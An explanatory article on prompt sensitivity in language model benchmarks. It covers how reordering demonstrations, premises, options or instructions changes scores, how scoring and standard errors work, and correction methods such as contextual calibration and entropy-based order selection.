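# Prompt sensitivity: how small edits such as sentence order change a language model's score, and how to evaluate prompts in view of it

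## Prompts, test items and scores

A language model is a program that receives text and continues it. The text it receives before it answers is its prompt. Prompt sensitivity is how much the model's answers, or its score on a test, change when someone edits the prompt but leaves the question and its correct answer as they were. Such an edit can be as slight as putting two sentences in the other order. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, took a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 93.4% correct to 54.3%, barely better than guessing, just by rearranging the four solved examples in its prompt. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, still count prompt sensitivity among the limitations that OpenAI's later models share with it. (They reviewed documents and earlier studies, and did not measure how large the effect is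 now.)

### The parts of a prompt

Here is a short prompt of the kind that evaluators, the people who run such tests, give to a model:

```
Answer each question with the letter of the correct option.

Question: Which of these animals is a mammal?
A. trout
B. bat
C. eagle
D. frog
Answer: B

Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
A. carbon dioxide
B. helium
C. neon
D. oxygen
Answer: A

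Question: Tom is older than Mina. Ravi is older than Tom.
Mina is older than Lena. Who is the oldest?
A. Lena
B. Mina
C. Ravi
D. Tom
Answer:
```

The first line is the instruction. The two solved questions are demonstrations, which show the model the task and the answer format. A prompt with a few demonstrations is few-shot, and one with none is zero-shot. The evaluator wants the model to answer the last question, which has three premises and four options. The prompt ends with "Answer:" so that the model will continue with its answer. The correct answer is Ravi (C).

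Papers often call the demonstrations "training examples", as Zhao and colleagues do. The name is slightly misleading, because the demonstrations are only additional input text and don't change the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that are set during training).

Now the same prompt after four edits:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
A. carbon dioxide
B. helium
C. neon
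D. oxygen
Answer: A

Question: Which of these animals is a mammal?
A. trout
B. bat
C. eagle
D. frog
Answer: B

Question: Mina is older than Lena. Tom is older than Mina.
Ravi is older than Tom. Who is the oldest?
A. Ravi
B. Lena
C. Tom
D. Mina

Answer each question with the letter of the correct option.
Answer:
```

The demonstrations are swapped, so the last solved answer before the open question is now B instead of A. The instruction has moved from the top to the end. The premises are now in ascending order, from Lena to Ravi. The options are also reordered, with Ravi now at A. Ravi is still the correct answer, but the evaluator has to change the answer key to A.

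Each of these is a task-preserving edit, meaning that it doesn't change the question or its correct answer. All four only rearrange what was already in the prompt, so any change they cause in the model's answers is an order effect. Rewording the instruction as "Pick the right letter" or replacing "A." with "(A)" would also preserve the task, but a resulting change in the answers would count as prompt sensitivity, not as an order effect.

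Even this small prompt can be written in many equivalent ways. Two orders of the demonstrations, two places for the instruction, six orders of the premises and twenty-four orders of the final options make 2 × 2 × 6 × 24 = 576 prompts, not counting reorderings of the options inside the demonstrations. An evaluator who runs one of them usually doesn't think of it as a choice among 576.

### From answers to a score

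A benchmark is a fixed collection of items, each a test question with its correct answer. To test a model on an item, a program inserts the question into a template, the fixed wording and layout that every item shares. In the sample, the template is everything except the last question and its options. A benchmark of 500 items therefore produces 500 prompts that are identical until the final block, and any awkwardness in the template appears in all of them.

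The model then has to answer, and it does so one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). It assigns a probability to every token that could come next; a program picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The rule for picking is the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

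$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1 these probabilities are unchanged, so the model answers C six times in ten on average. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of C approaches 1, and sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding.

So an item that the model gets right 60% of the time at temperature 1 will be right every time at temperature 0. For this reason Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises evaluators not to lower the temperature merely to get steadier scores, because they would be measuring a different behaviour. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee the same answer every time, as Anthropic warns in the reference for its API (the interface that other people's programs use to call a model). *Best Practice* (2026),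 a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, attributes this to causes such as the way a provider batches requests. Differences between runs of an identical prompt are called run-to-run noise, and evaluators have to rule it out before attributing a changed answer to a changed prompt.

Evaluators cannot set the temperature with some recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* allows it only when the model's reasoning, the working-out it does before answering, is off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, requests that set the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026.

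The next step is to determine which option the model chose. Under generation scoring, the model writes its answer and a program looks for the choice in the text, using a rule such as "take the letter after the last 'Answer:'". If the model writes "Ravi is the oldest" without giving a letter, the program finds no choice and marks the item wrong.

Under likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The evaluator looks up the probability the model assigns to each option as the continuation of the prompt and records the option with the highest. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model assigns 0.05 to A, 0.02 to B, 0.09 to C and 0.04 to D, with the remaining 0.80 on other tokens, mostly ones that would start a sentence. Likelihood scoring records C, which is correct. Under generation scoring, the same model would most likely have written a sentence, and its score would have depended on what that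 sentence said.

The evaluator can also compare the answers' full texts instead of their letters. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe a cloze template, which leaves the options out of the prompt altogether; the evaluator then checks how probable "Ravi", "Tom" and the others are as continuations. For a prompt $x$ and an option $a$ made of tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the quantity to compare is

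$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_j \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Each further token can only lower this sum of log-probabilities, which puts long options at a disadvantage. A one-token option with probability 0.2 beats a three-token option whose tokens have probability 0.5 each, because 0.5³ is 0.125. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens makes the longer option win, at −0.69 per token against −1.61. Both rules are in use. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes several such corrections and notes that papers typically don't report details of this kind.

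The choice of method depends mostly on the model. Likelihood scoring is more common during pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to continue text but not yet to answer questions. After that, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), matching the written answer is standard. Some studies need both methods. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) uses likelihoods over the options when Google's Gemma 4 answers straight away, and the letter in a final "Answer:" line when it reasons first. The choice also depends on access to the probabilities. Many providers don't reveal them, and OpenAI reveals GPT-5.4's only with reasoning off, so evaluators can only use generation scoring for a model that reasons behind such an interface.

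Evaluators use multiple-choice items largely because they are easy to mark. Without the options, "Ravi", "It has to be Ravi" and "the one who isn't Tom, Mina or Lena" would all be correct answers to the sample question. What Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem of evaluating language models is that the same answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two texts mean the same thing are the models being tested. Many evaluators accept this circularity and use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers, often with a rubric that describes what each mark requires. The International Network recommends comparing a judge's marks with human ones on a representative sample. A judge also has its own prompt, which presents the question, answer and rubric in some order, so prompt sensitivity can affect the score during marking too.

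The template, order of the options, decoding and scoring method make up the evaluation setup. People often call it the harness, after software such as Biderman and colleagues' Language Model Evaluation Harness.

### How precise a score is

Accuracy is the share of items that the model got right. A model with 400 correct answers on 500 items has an accuracy of 80%. If accuracy falls to 76% with another template, the drop is 4 percentage points (80 − 76), or 5% in relative terms (4 ÷ 80). Confusing the two makes effects look larger or smaller than they are.

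The standard deviation measures how far a set of numbers typically lies from its average. If a model answers 400 of 500 test items correctly, and each correct answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, the average mark is 0.8. The 400 correct marks lie 0.2 above the average and the 100 wrong ones lie 0.8 below it. The average squared distance is (400 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.64) / 500 = 0.16, and its square root, 0.4, is the standard deviation of the marks. The same calculation applies to whole scores. If a researcher tries twenty templates, the standard deviation of the twenty accuracies measures how much the score varies with the template.

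The standard error applies to the score itself. Imagine drawing a fresh set of 500 items from the same supply of possible questions, over and over, and computing the accuracy each time. The standard error is the standard deviation of those accuracies. Nobody has to do the drawing, because for right-or-wrong marks Miller gives the formula

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

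where $\bar{s}$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of items. That is about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 76.5% to 83.5%. Since $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The standard error of 1.8 points covers chance variation in which items the benchmark contains and, if the evaluator samples the answers, in the sampling. The formula doesn't account for the template, which all 500 prompts share. If the other order of the demonstrations would have lowered the accuracy to 70%, the interval would still be 76.5% to 83.5%.

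### What people do with the scores

Prompt sensitivity matters in practice because people act on the scores. A developer tries two prompts and ships the one that did better. Researchers use scores to compare models, and companies use them to decide which model to deploy. Biderman and colleagues point out that officials also consult them when considering new rules. In its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST expects evaluations to inform what organisations buy, but concedes that consistent practices for them "are only beginning to emerge". These scores often rest on a single wording, since most benchmarks offer little variation in prompts, as Qian and colleagues found.

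The choice of prompt matters more in safety tests, where a low score is reassuring. The International Network cautions that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. If an evaluator uses such a prompt to test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a capable model looks harmless, and an attacker may later find a better prompt.

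## When a small edit leaves the task unchanged

Prompt sensitivity is a fault in a model only if the edit leaves the task unchanged, because an edit that changes the question can also change the correct answer.

To put that exactly, let $A(x)$ be the set of answers that a careful reader could defend from the text of prompt $x$. An edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ is task-preserving if

$$A(x') = A(x)$$

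once the answer key follows any options that have moved. For the sample question about ages, both sets contain only Ravi. An edit can break the equality by making a different answer correct. It can also leave the old answer standing and make a second one defensible beside it, which is easy to miss because the key still looks right. And since an edit to a template reaches every item, the equality has to hold for each of them. Reversing the options is harmless on most multiple-choice items, but not on one whose last option is "both A and B".

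### Three ways to check

No program can determine $A(x)$ from a prompt, so researchers use more practical tests. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adds typos, stray spaces, paraphrases and other noise to existing benchmarks. An edit passes its test, which I'll call the answer test, if the correct answer stays the same and the edit removes no information that a reader needs to find it. GPT-5 applied this test to 2,400 edited questions, and 99.8% passed. In the five failures, the edit had damaged a word or symbol essential to the logic, for instance by splitting "greater than" or deleting the "of" in a statement about quantities. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. The 99.8% figure covers typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words, which Romanou and colleagues considered their riskiest edits, but not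 reordered sentences.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires a stricter condition because its statistical method treats the prompts in a study as random draws from a pool of equally suitable prompts, which statisticians call exchangeable. These prompts must all measure the same ability, so Messing holds constant the task, the benchmark content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method.

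One of Messing's own prompts arguably passes the answer test but fails this same-ability test. Messing wrote five prompts for MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, and this one left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to it ran on until the length limit cut them off. The questions, their correct answers, and the information needed to work them out were unchanged, but the answer format was different, so Messing excluded the prompt. Across the other four prompts, wording accounts for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Including the fifth and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

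However, Messing's condition excludes some small edits. If "benchmark content" is read literally, it includes the sentences of each question, so the condition covers changes to a template but not reordering the premises within an item. It also excludes adding "think step by step", which doesn't change any correct answer but does change how much the model reasons. Messing would study that as a separate factor.

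Another test is whether a competent human would answer both versions alike. People tend to apply this reader test without naming it, and it is the closest of the three to the definition. Romanou and colleagues appeal to something like it when they defend typos as fair edits, on the grounds that the person who typed the question still expects the same answer, even though a typo can completely change the tokens a model receives.

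### Where order carries meaning

The tests agree most easily on pure logic. The premises "If A then B", "If B then C" and "A is true" imply C in all six possible orders, because order doesn't affect what follows from a set of premises. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles of this kind made from nonsense words, with rules such as "If duve, then dax", so that no story could suggest a natural order. If a model proves the conclusion from one order but not another, a change in the task can't explain the difference.

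Chen and colleagues also reordered arithmetic stories, and there the matter gets harder. Their collection, R-GSM, has 220 pairs of problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. One of them is about a man called Thomas, who withdraws $1,000 in twenty-dollar bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into fives. How many fives does he have? In the reordered version, the sentence "He lost 10 bills while getting home" comes last, just before the question. All four models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best of them GPT-4-turbo, solved the original and failed the reordered version. The answer key says 240, and GPT-4-turbo arrived at 290:

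| Event | Loss on the way from the bank | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws $1,000 in twenties | 50 bills | 50 bills |
| Loses 10 bills | 40 bills | |
| Spends half of the bills | 20 bills ($400) | 25 bills ($500) |
| Triples his money | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Changes it into fives | 240 bills | 300 bills |
| Loses 10 bills | | 290 bills |

Three clues in the text point to 240 rather than 290. Thomas spends the money "after getting home", so a loss "while getting home" should have happened earlier. The phrase "remaining bills" suggests that some were already gone. The loss is also in the past tense, while the rest of the story is in the present. But the sentence about the loss follows two sentences containing "then", so it reads like the next event, and the past tense may mean only that the loss happened before the final count. Thomas could have gone out to change his money and dropped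 ten fives on the way back, which would make 290 right. The text supports 240 better, but a careful reader could defend 290, so the edit doesn't clearly preserve the task. Adding "before he spent any" to the sentence about the loss would have removed the ambiguity.

Chen and colleagues built R-GSM in a way that makes such cases more likely. They did discard problems that had no alternative order with the same answer, such as stories that must follow a chain of causes. For the rest, a program tried one order after another until a model failed, and the researchers then checked by hand whether the failing order preserved the answer. A search for failures will tend to find ambiguous orders, and a checker who already knows that the answer is 240 will easily spot the clues that lead to it.

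It is hard to tell how much of R-GSM this affects. Chen and colleagues sorted the errors that appeared only after reordering, and attributed 45% of GPT-4-turbo's to overlooking the order of events. For the other three models the share was between 22% and 35%. Some of those stories may be clear, and ambiguity about time could hardly explain the remaining errors. In another R-GSM problem, Larry has a third as many gerbils as fish, and only the next sentence gives the number of fish, as three times the number of rabbits. This problem has no events to put in order, so a reader only has to read on to find the number of fish, and only one total is possible. GPT-3.5-turbo made a clear error by taking a third of the number of rabbits instead.

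Sharma, Barman and colleagues (2025), in *DIMSUM*, give the general reason why stories differ from logic: in ordinary language, the order of sentences is part of what they mean. If Pat took off his shoes and got in bed, most people assume that the shoes came off first. Swap the two sentences and Pat gets into bed with his shoes on. Order also affects what a pronoun refers to. Suppose that John picked 3 apples, Sam picked 4, and "he then picked 2 more". Most native speakers take "he" to be Sam, according to Sharma and colleagues, and John if the first two sentences trade places. (They appeal to speakers' intuitions here and don't report an experiment.)

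The question that follows the apple sentences determines whether swapping them changes the task. The answer to "How many apples did Sam pick?" is 6 before the swap and 4 after it, while the answer to "How many apples did they pick altogether?" is 9 both times. An evaluator therefore can't swap the first two sentences throughout a benchmark without checking each item.

Sharma and colleagues still agree with the answer key on the problem about Thomas's banknotes. They had Llama 3.1 70B write out the events of the story and the relations between them before answering. It moved the loss back to second in the order of events and answered 240. This is some evidence that the text contains enough clues to work out the order, but the model was also instructed to look for time references and adjust the order accordingly, a hint GPT-4-turbo did not get.

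Reordering a list of instructions can also change the task. In "Translate the letter into French. Correct the spelling mistakes.", swapping the two steps changes which language's spelling needs correcting. "Keep the answer under fifty words. Mention every side effect." makes two demands that may conflict. If the drug has thirty side effects, an answer can't meet both, and a reader might well take the order as a sign of which matters more. Swapping them may therefore change the priority, and with it the task. Adding "if you can't do both, stay under fifty words" sets the priority, and the demands can then go in either order.

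### People are sensitive to order too

The reader test is complicated by the fact that people don't always answer both versions alike. For example, the rule "if it's Sunday, the shop is closed" and the fact that the shop is open together imply that it isn't Sunday. People find this inference fairly difficult, and *The effect of premise order in conditional reasoning* (Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso, 1997) found that they draw it more often if they read the fact before the rule. Order made no difference for the easier inference, from "it's Sunday" to "the shop is closed".

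Chen and colleagues cite this result to argue that order has no drastic effect on people in puzzles like theirs, which use only the easier inference. The comparison is loose, as they partly acknowledge, because Girotto and colleagues moved a fact in front of a rule, whereas Chen and colleagues shuffled up to twelve relevant rules.

People can do noticeably worse when they have to connect several premises given in an awkward order. *The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* describes an experiment by Knauff and colleagues with three premises about four objects, such as "A is left of B". Participants made errors on 39.7% of the problems when each premise shared an object with the one before it, and on 50% when the first two premises had no object in common. The question about ages in the sample prompt would have the second form if it began "Mina is older than Lena. Ravi is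 older than Tom." A later study replicated the effect. Other evidence is less clear. *What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* cites studies that found no such advantage for connected premises, though its example of a disconnected problem is mild, with two premises that both mention the same person.

Some of these effects seem to depend on how people expect others to communicate. People do better on problems that allow two arrangements of the objects when the premise that causes the ambiguity comes last, as *The mental model theory of spatial reasoning re-examined* predicted from a theory about what listeners treat as relevant. *Factors affecting the difficulty of comparison type word problems in primary mathematics* found that the order of the numbers in a word problem also affected its difficulty for 651 Hungarian pupils, but less than features such as the operation required.

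The same order of premises can mislead both people and models. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, but in an earlier experiment 60% of people thought it did. One explanation is that people match Sally's king to the first alternative and then stop considering the second. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, generated 383 problems designed to provoke errors of this kind. Reversing the premises turned many of the models' fallacies into correct answers, including half of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

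The reader test should therefore be based on the answer a competent reader would stand by after checking it with pen and paper, not on error rates. Excluding every edit that makes people stumble would exclude Knauff's spatial problems, even though their premises fix the same answer in any order. Those problems pass if readers can check their work, but Thomas's banknotes don't clearly pass, because two readers could both check their work and still disagree.

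Comparing human and model error rates on the same items can also show whether an edit makes a task harder in general or only for models. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), people inferred the pattern behind an analogy equally well when the word pairs were reordered, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 got worse. In the study's other tests of order and distraction, performance fell about equally for people and models, so those drops are little evidence of a weakness specific to models.

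Sensitivity to a small edit can be a defect in a model even if people share it. Few people would accept a calculator that made human mistakes. Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025), in *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, argue roughly this about premises that relate nonsense syllables to one another. They concede that shuffling the premises may make the problem harder for people, but the derivations required are the same, so a lower score would suggest that a model lacks the general ability. The four models they tested performed well despite the shuffling. Their argument seems right if the aim is to know whether a model can be trusted with a logical task, but a claim that models reason less well than people also requires the human results.

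### Paraphrases written by a model

Many studies use a language model to reword their prompts, which is inexpensive. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o, and three human annotators gave about 98% of its paraphrases one of the top two marks on a five-point scale. These ratings suggest that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, but they don't show whether the new wording is as hard as the old.

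Rewording a question may change how hard it is, even if the meaning stays the same. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 43.5% on the original questions and 46.7% when GPT-4o had freely reworded them. Models may cope well with paraphrase, but Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a model's rewriting makes questions easier by standardising the language, or that models do better on text written by a model. If so, an evaluator who tests only such paraphrases will underestimate how much the varied wording of real users matters. The paraphrases didn't help every model, since GPT-5 lost between four and six points on them.

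A paraphrase can also make a task harder by removing an accidental hint. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested people and GPT-4 on choosing which of two stories was the better analogy to another story. People were right 78% of the time whether the correct story came first or second. Paraphrasing the correct story lowered their accuracy to 70%, perhaps because the original had shared some wording with the story it matched. GPT-4's accuracy fell more than people's did, but the study used only 18 stories, too few to establish that the difference was real.

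## Changing the order of the examples in a prompt

Swapping two examples in a prompt tests the effect of order more cleanly than rearranging a story or a list of instructions, because it doesn't change the question the model has to answer. In the best-known experiments, from 2021, the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 could fall sharply after such a swap. Newer models mostly show smaller effects, but the size varies greatly by task.

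### The pull of the last label

Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the examples in a prompt could lower a model's score from 93.4% to 54.3% on SST-2, a benchmark in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and ran each set in all 24 orders on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They cite the drop to show how far a score can move, so it is probably closer to the extreme than the average. However, reordering just two examples caused a drop almost as large. The model scored 88.5% when a complaint about a Disney sequel came before praise for an independent film, and 51.3% when the two were swapped.

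About half of the reviews in SST-2 are positive, so a model that gives every review the same label scores about 50%. GPT-3 came close to doing this after three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one, labelling nearly 90% of the reviews negative. Zhao and colleagues call this tendency to repeat answers from the end of the prompt recency bias. They note that order can matter because these models process text from left to right. The bias also appeared when GPT-3 completed facts such as "Obama was born in". It repeated the fourth demonstration's answer 16.1 percentage points more often than that answer was correct, and the first demonstration's answer 8.5 points more often.

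GPT-3 also favoured whichever label was most frequent among the demonstrations, and words that were common in its training text. On DBPedia, a benchmark that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Reordering the demonstrations doesn't change these frequencies, so these two biases can't produce an order effect on their own, but recency bias can add to them or counteract them. That may be why the pair of film reviews did so well with the positive one last, since recency bias towards "positive" could have cancelled an existing bias towards "negative".

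### Correcting the tilt

The biases mostly shift the model's probabilities in one direction. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 labelled many negative reviews as positive because it gave them a probability of being positive above the usual cut-off of 50%. A cut-off of 68% would have made it 94% accurate, but the right cut-off is hard to find without labelled reviews.

Their solution, contextual calibration, is to give the model an input with no content. The evaluator puts "N/A" where the review should go. An unbiased model would split its probability equally between the two labels, but in their example GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive", leaving 38.2% for "Negative". For each real review $x$, the evaluator divides the probability of each label $v$ by the probability that "N/A" received, and takes the label with the larger result:

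$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_v \frac{P(v \mid x)}{P(v \mid \text{N/A})}$$

Suppose the model gives a review 0.55 for Positive and 0.45 for Negative, so its uncorrected answer is Positive. The correction changes the answer to Negative, because Positive now gets 0.55/0.618 ≈ 0.89 and Negative gets 0.45/0.382 ≈ 1.18. This moves the cut-off for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. Each order of the demonstrations gets its own cut-off, because the evaluator puts "N/A" into the same prompt as the reviews.

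With four demonstrations, calibration raised the small GPT-3's average on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic, it raised the largest GPT-3's average from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation over five sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. But on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, the small model's standard deviation rose from 11.5 points to 13.2.

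Those standard deviations come from different demonstrations in arbitrary orders, so they mix the effect of order with the effect of the examples. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, calibrated GPT-2 under every possible order of two demonstrations. Accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely between orders. The reason may be that some orders do more than bias the model toward one label. If the model gives some negative reviews a higher probability of being positive than it gives to positive ones, moving the cut-off can't fix that.

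### A good order for one model

Lu and colleagues also ran a fixed set of four film reviews, two positive and two negative, in all 24 orders on models ranging from GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored above 90% in its best order and close to chance in others. Size helped on this task, where the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Size helped less on Subj, a benchmark of subjective and objective sentences, where the same model averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

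Adding more demonstrations raised GPT-2's accuracy, but the spread in accuracy between orders stayed wide and sometimes grew. Lu and colleagues concluded that order sensitivity was probably a fundamental problem with learning from demonstrations, however many there are.

They also found no order that suited every model. One order scored 88.7% on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on the next size down. They then ranked the 24 orders by score on each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was 0.05.

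That last number is weaker evidence than it looks. Lu and colleagues scored their prompts on 256 reviews, so 0.6 points is only one or two reviews. If the largest model's 24 scores were as close together as its standard deviation suggests, its ranking of the orders was mostly luck and could hardly have correlated with anything. The drop from 88.7% to 51.6% is better evidence that good orders don't carry over from one model to another.

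The six possible patterns of labels, such as positive-positive-negative-negative, didn't rank the same across models either. This is hard to explain by recency bias alone, because if every model leaned towards the last label to a similar degree, the patterns should have ranked similarly on all of them. In most of the bad orders, though, the model gave one label far too often.

### Choosing an order without labelled data

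Lu and colleagues turned that symptom into a method for picking an order when the evaluator has only the four demonstrations and no other labelled items:

1. Write out the demonstrations in all 24 orders, which gives 24 candidate prompts.
2. Let the model continue each prompt freely. Since the prompt is a series of labelled reviews, the model tends to write another one.
3. Collect these invented reviews and throw away their labels, which may be wrong.
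4. Under each candidate prompt, have the model label all the invented reviews.
5. Keep the four orders under which it uses the labels most evenly.

The measure of evenness is entropy. If $p_v$ is the share of the invented reviews that get label $v$, then

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

If the model labels 22 of 24 reviews positive under a given order, that order has an entropy of 0.29. A split of 13 to 11 gives 0.69, almost the maximum for two labels. Lu and colleagues call this measure global entropy. Their variant, local entropy, applies the formula to the model's probabilities for each review and averages the results, so an order that makes the model very confident about every review scores low.

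An even split doesn't mean that the labels are right, because a model that answered at random would score close to the maximum global entropy. The method assumes that bad orders fail in the particular way Lu and colleagues observed and that the true labels are roughly balanced.

Across eleven classification benchmarks, choosing orders by global entropy improved the tested models' accuracy by 13% in relative terms, and choosing them by local entropy improved it by 9.6%. On SST-2, GPT-2 with 0.8 billion parameters rose from 74.5% to 84.8%. The four best orders for that model, picked using the correct answers, averaged 88.9%. The largest GPT-3 gained nothing on SST-2 because its accuracy hardly varied with order. On TREC, whose labels are unevenly distributed, the smallest GPT-2 lost three points, though the larger ones gained slightly.

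Newer models may gain less from these rules. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, retested both on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, small models from 2024. With four demonstrations, Qwen averaged 71.2% over five classification benchmarks whether they left the order alone or chose it by global entropy, while Llama rose from 70.7% to 71.7%. Trying random orders on labelled items did better, at 73.6% for Qwen and 73.3% for Llama. However, they describe the entropy rules as favouring orders that make the model confident, which is nearly the opposite of what Lu and colleagues proposed, so if they ran the rules as described, they tested a different method.

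### How large the effect is in newer models

In *Order Matters* (November 2025), Li, Wang and colleagues compared the effect of reordering a prompt's examples with the effect of choosing different ones. For each benchmark, they built ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and scored the resulting 100 prompts on the same 500 test items. They measured the effect of order as the standard deviation of the ten scores within each set, averaged over the sets. They measured the effect of the choice of examples as the standard deviation across sets, with the order held fixed. Averaged over 15 models and seven benchmarks, the standard deviation was 1.97 points for order and 2.25 for the choice of examples.

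Many researchers had assumed that the choice of examples matters much more than their order. The comparison slightly understates the effect of choice in practice, because of how Li and colleagues fixed the order. In classification tasks, they sorted each set of examples by label and then applied the same shuffle to all ten sets. If every set had the same number of examples per label, as the set sizes suggest, the labels stayed in the same places while the texts changed. An evaluator who draws new examples changes both the texts and the sequence of labels, and could see a standard deviation of up to about 3 points.

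Larger models were somewhat steadier. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect of order fell from 2.23 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.19 at 7 billion. But the averages conceal large differences between benchmarks, as the results for the largest open model and for GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest version of GPT-5, make clear:

| Benchmark | Task | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | topic of a news story | 0.70 | 3.79 |
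| DBPedia | topic of an encyclopedia entry | 0.55 | 6.13 |
| NYT Topics | topic of a newspaper article | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| NYT Locations | place a newspaper article is about | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice academic questions | 5.29 | 1.09 |
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 2.04 | 0.98 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 0.64 | 2.18 |

(The numbers are average standard deviations over ten orders, in percentage points.)

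GPT-5 nano is very sensitive to example order on DBPedia and hardly at all on MMLU, while Gemma shows the opposite pattern. A model's robustness on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will be robust on another. Part of each sensitivity score could also be run-to-run noise, because the experiment compares different prompts without repeating identical ones.

### Ranges, standard deviations and worst cases

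The 1.97 points is a standard deviation, whereas Zhao and colleagues' 39 points is a range, the difference between the best and worst scores from 24 orders. A range is always larger than the standard deviation of the same scores, so comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate how much the effect has shrunk. If the scores follow a bell curve, the range of 24 of them averages about 3.9 standard deviations. A standard deviation of 1.97 would then correspond to a range of nearly 8 points, and GPT-5 nano's 6.13 on DBPedia to about 24.

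For the same small GPT-3 on SST-2, Lu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 10.7 points over five sets of demonstrations in 24 orders each, which would convert to a range of about 42 points. A fairer estimate of the decline is therefore a factor of five, though this still compares different tasks, and the older figure partly reflects which examples were used.

Someone relying on a prompt may care most about how the model scores with the worst order of examples. *PEARL* (2025) reports both the average score across orders and the score with the worst order. With three demonstrations and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task format), Mistral-7B averaged 66.6% over four tasks, and 56.1% with the worst order. A training method meant to make models less sensitive to order raised the worst-order score to 62.8%.

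Counting the changed answers can reveal more than any of these, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the score. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering twelve demonstrations did not change the average margin by which small open models favoured an answer. But on half of the prompts, the margin moved by more than one nat, which multiplies or divides the odds between two answers by more than 2.7.

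### Where order has mattered little

*Toward Regulatory Compliance* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2024) reports what may be the most exhaustive test. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo extract short summaries from users' descriptions of mobile apps, with six, seven or nine demonstrations depending on the kind of sentence. They tried every order of the demonstrations, which meant 362,880 orders when there were nine. They scored the summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures the length of the longest sequence of words a summary shares with a reference, and concluded that order had a negligible effect.

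The task probably explains part of this. The model had to copy words out of a sentence, so there was no small set of labels for a recency bias to favour. The evidence is also less precise than the number of orders suggests, because the three validation sets had only about 13, 17 and 51 sentences. K C and colleagues report variances of 0.00, 0.06 and 0.00. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reported variance of 0.00 could still mean a standard deviation of 7 points, since 0.07 squared is 0.0049, which rounds to 0.00.

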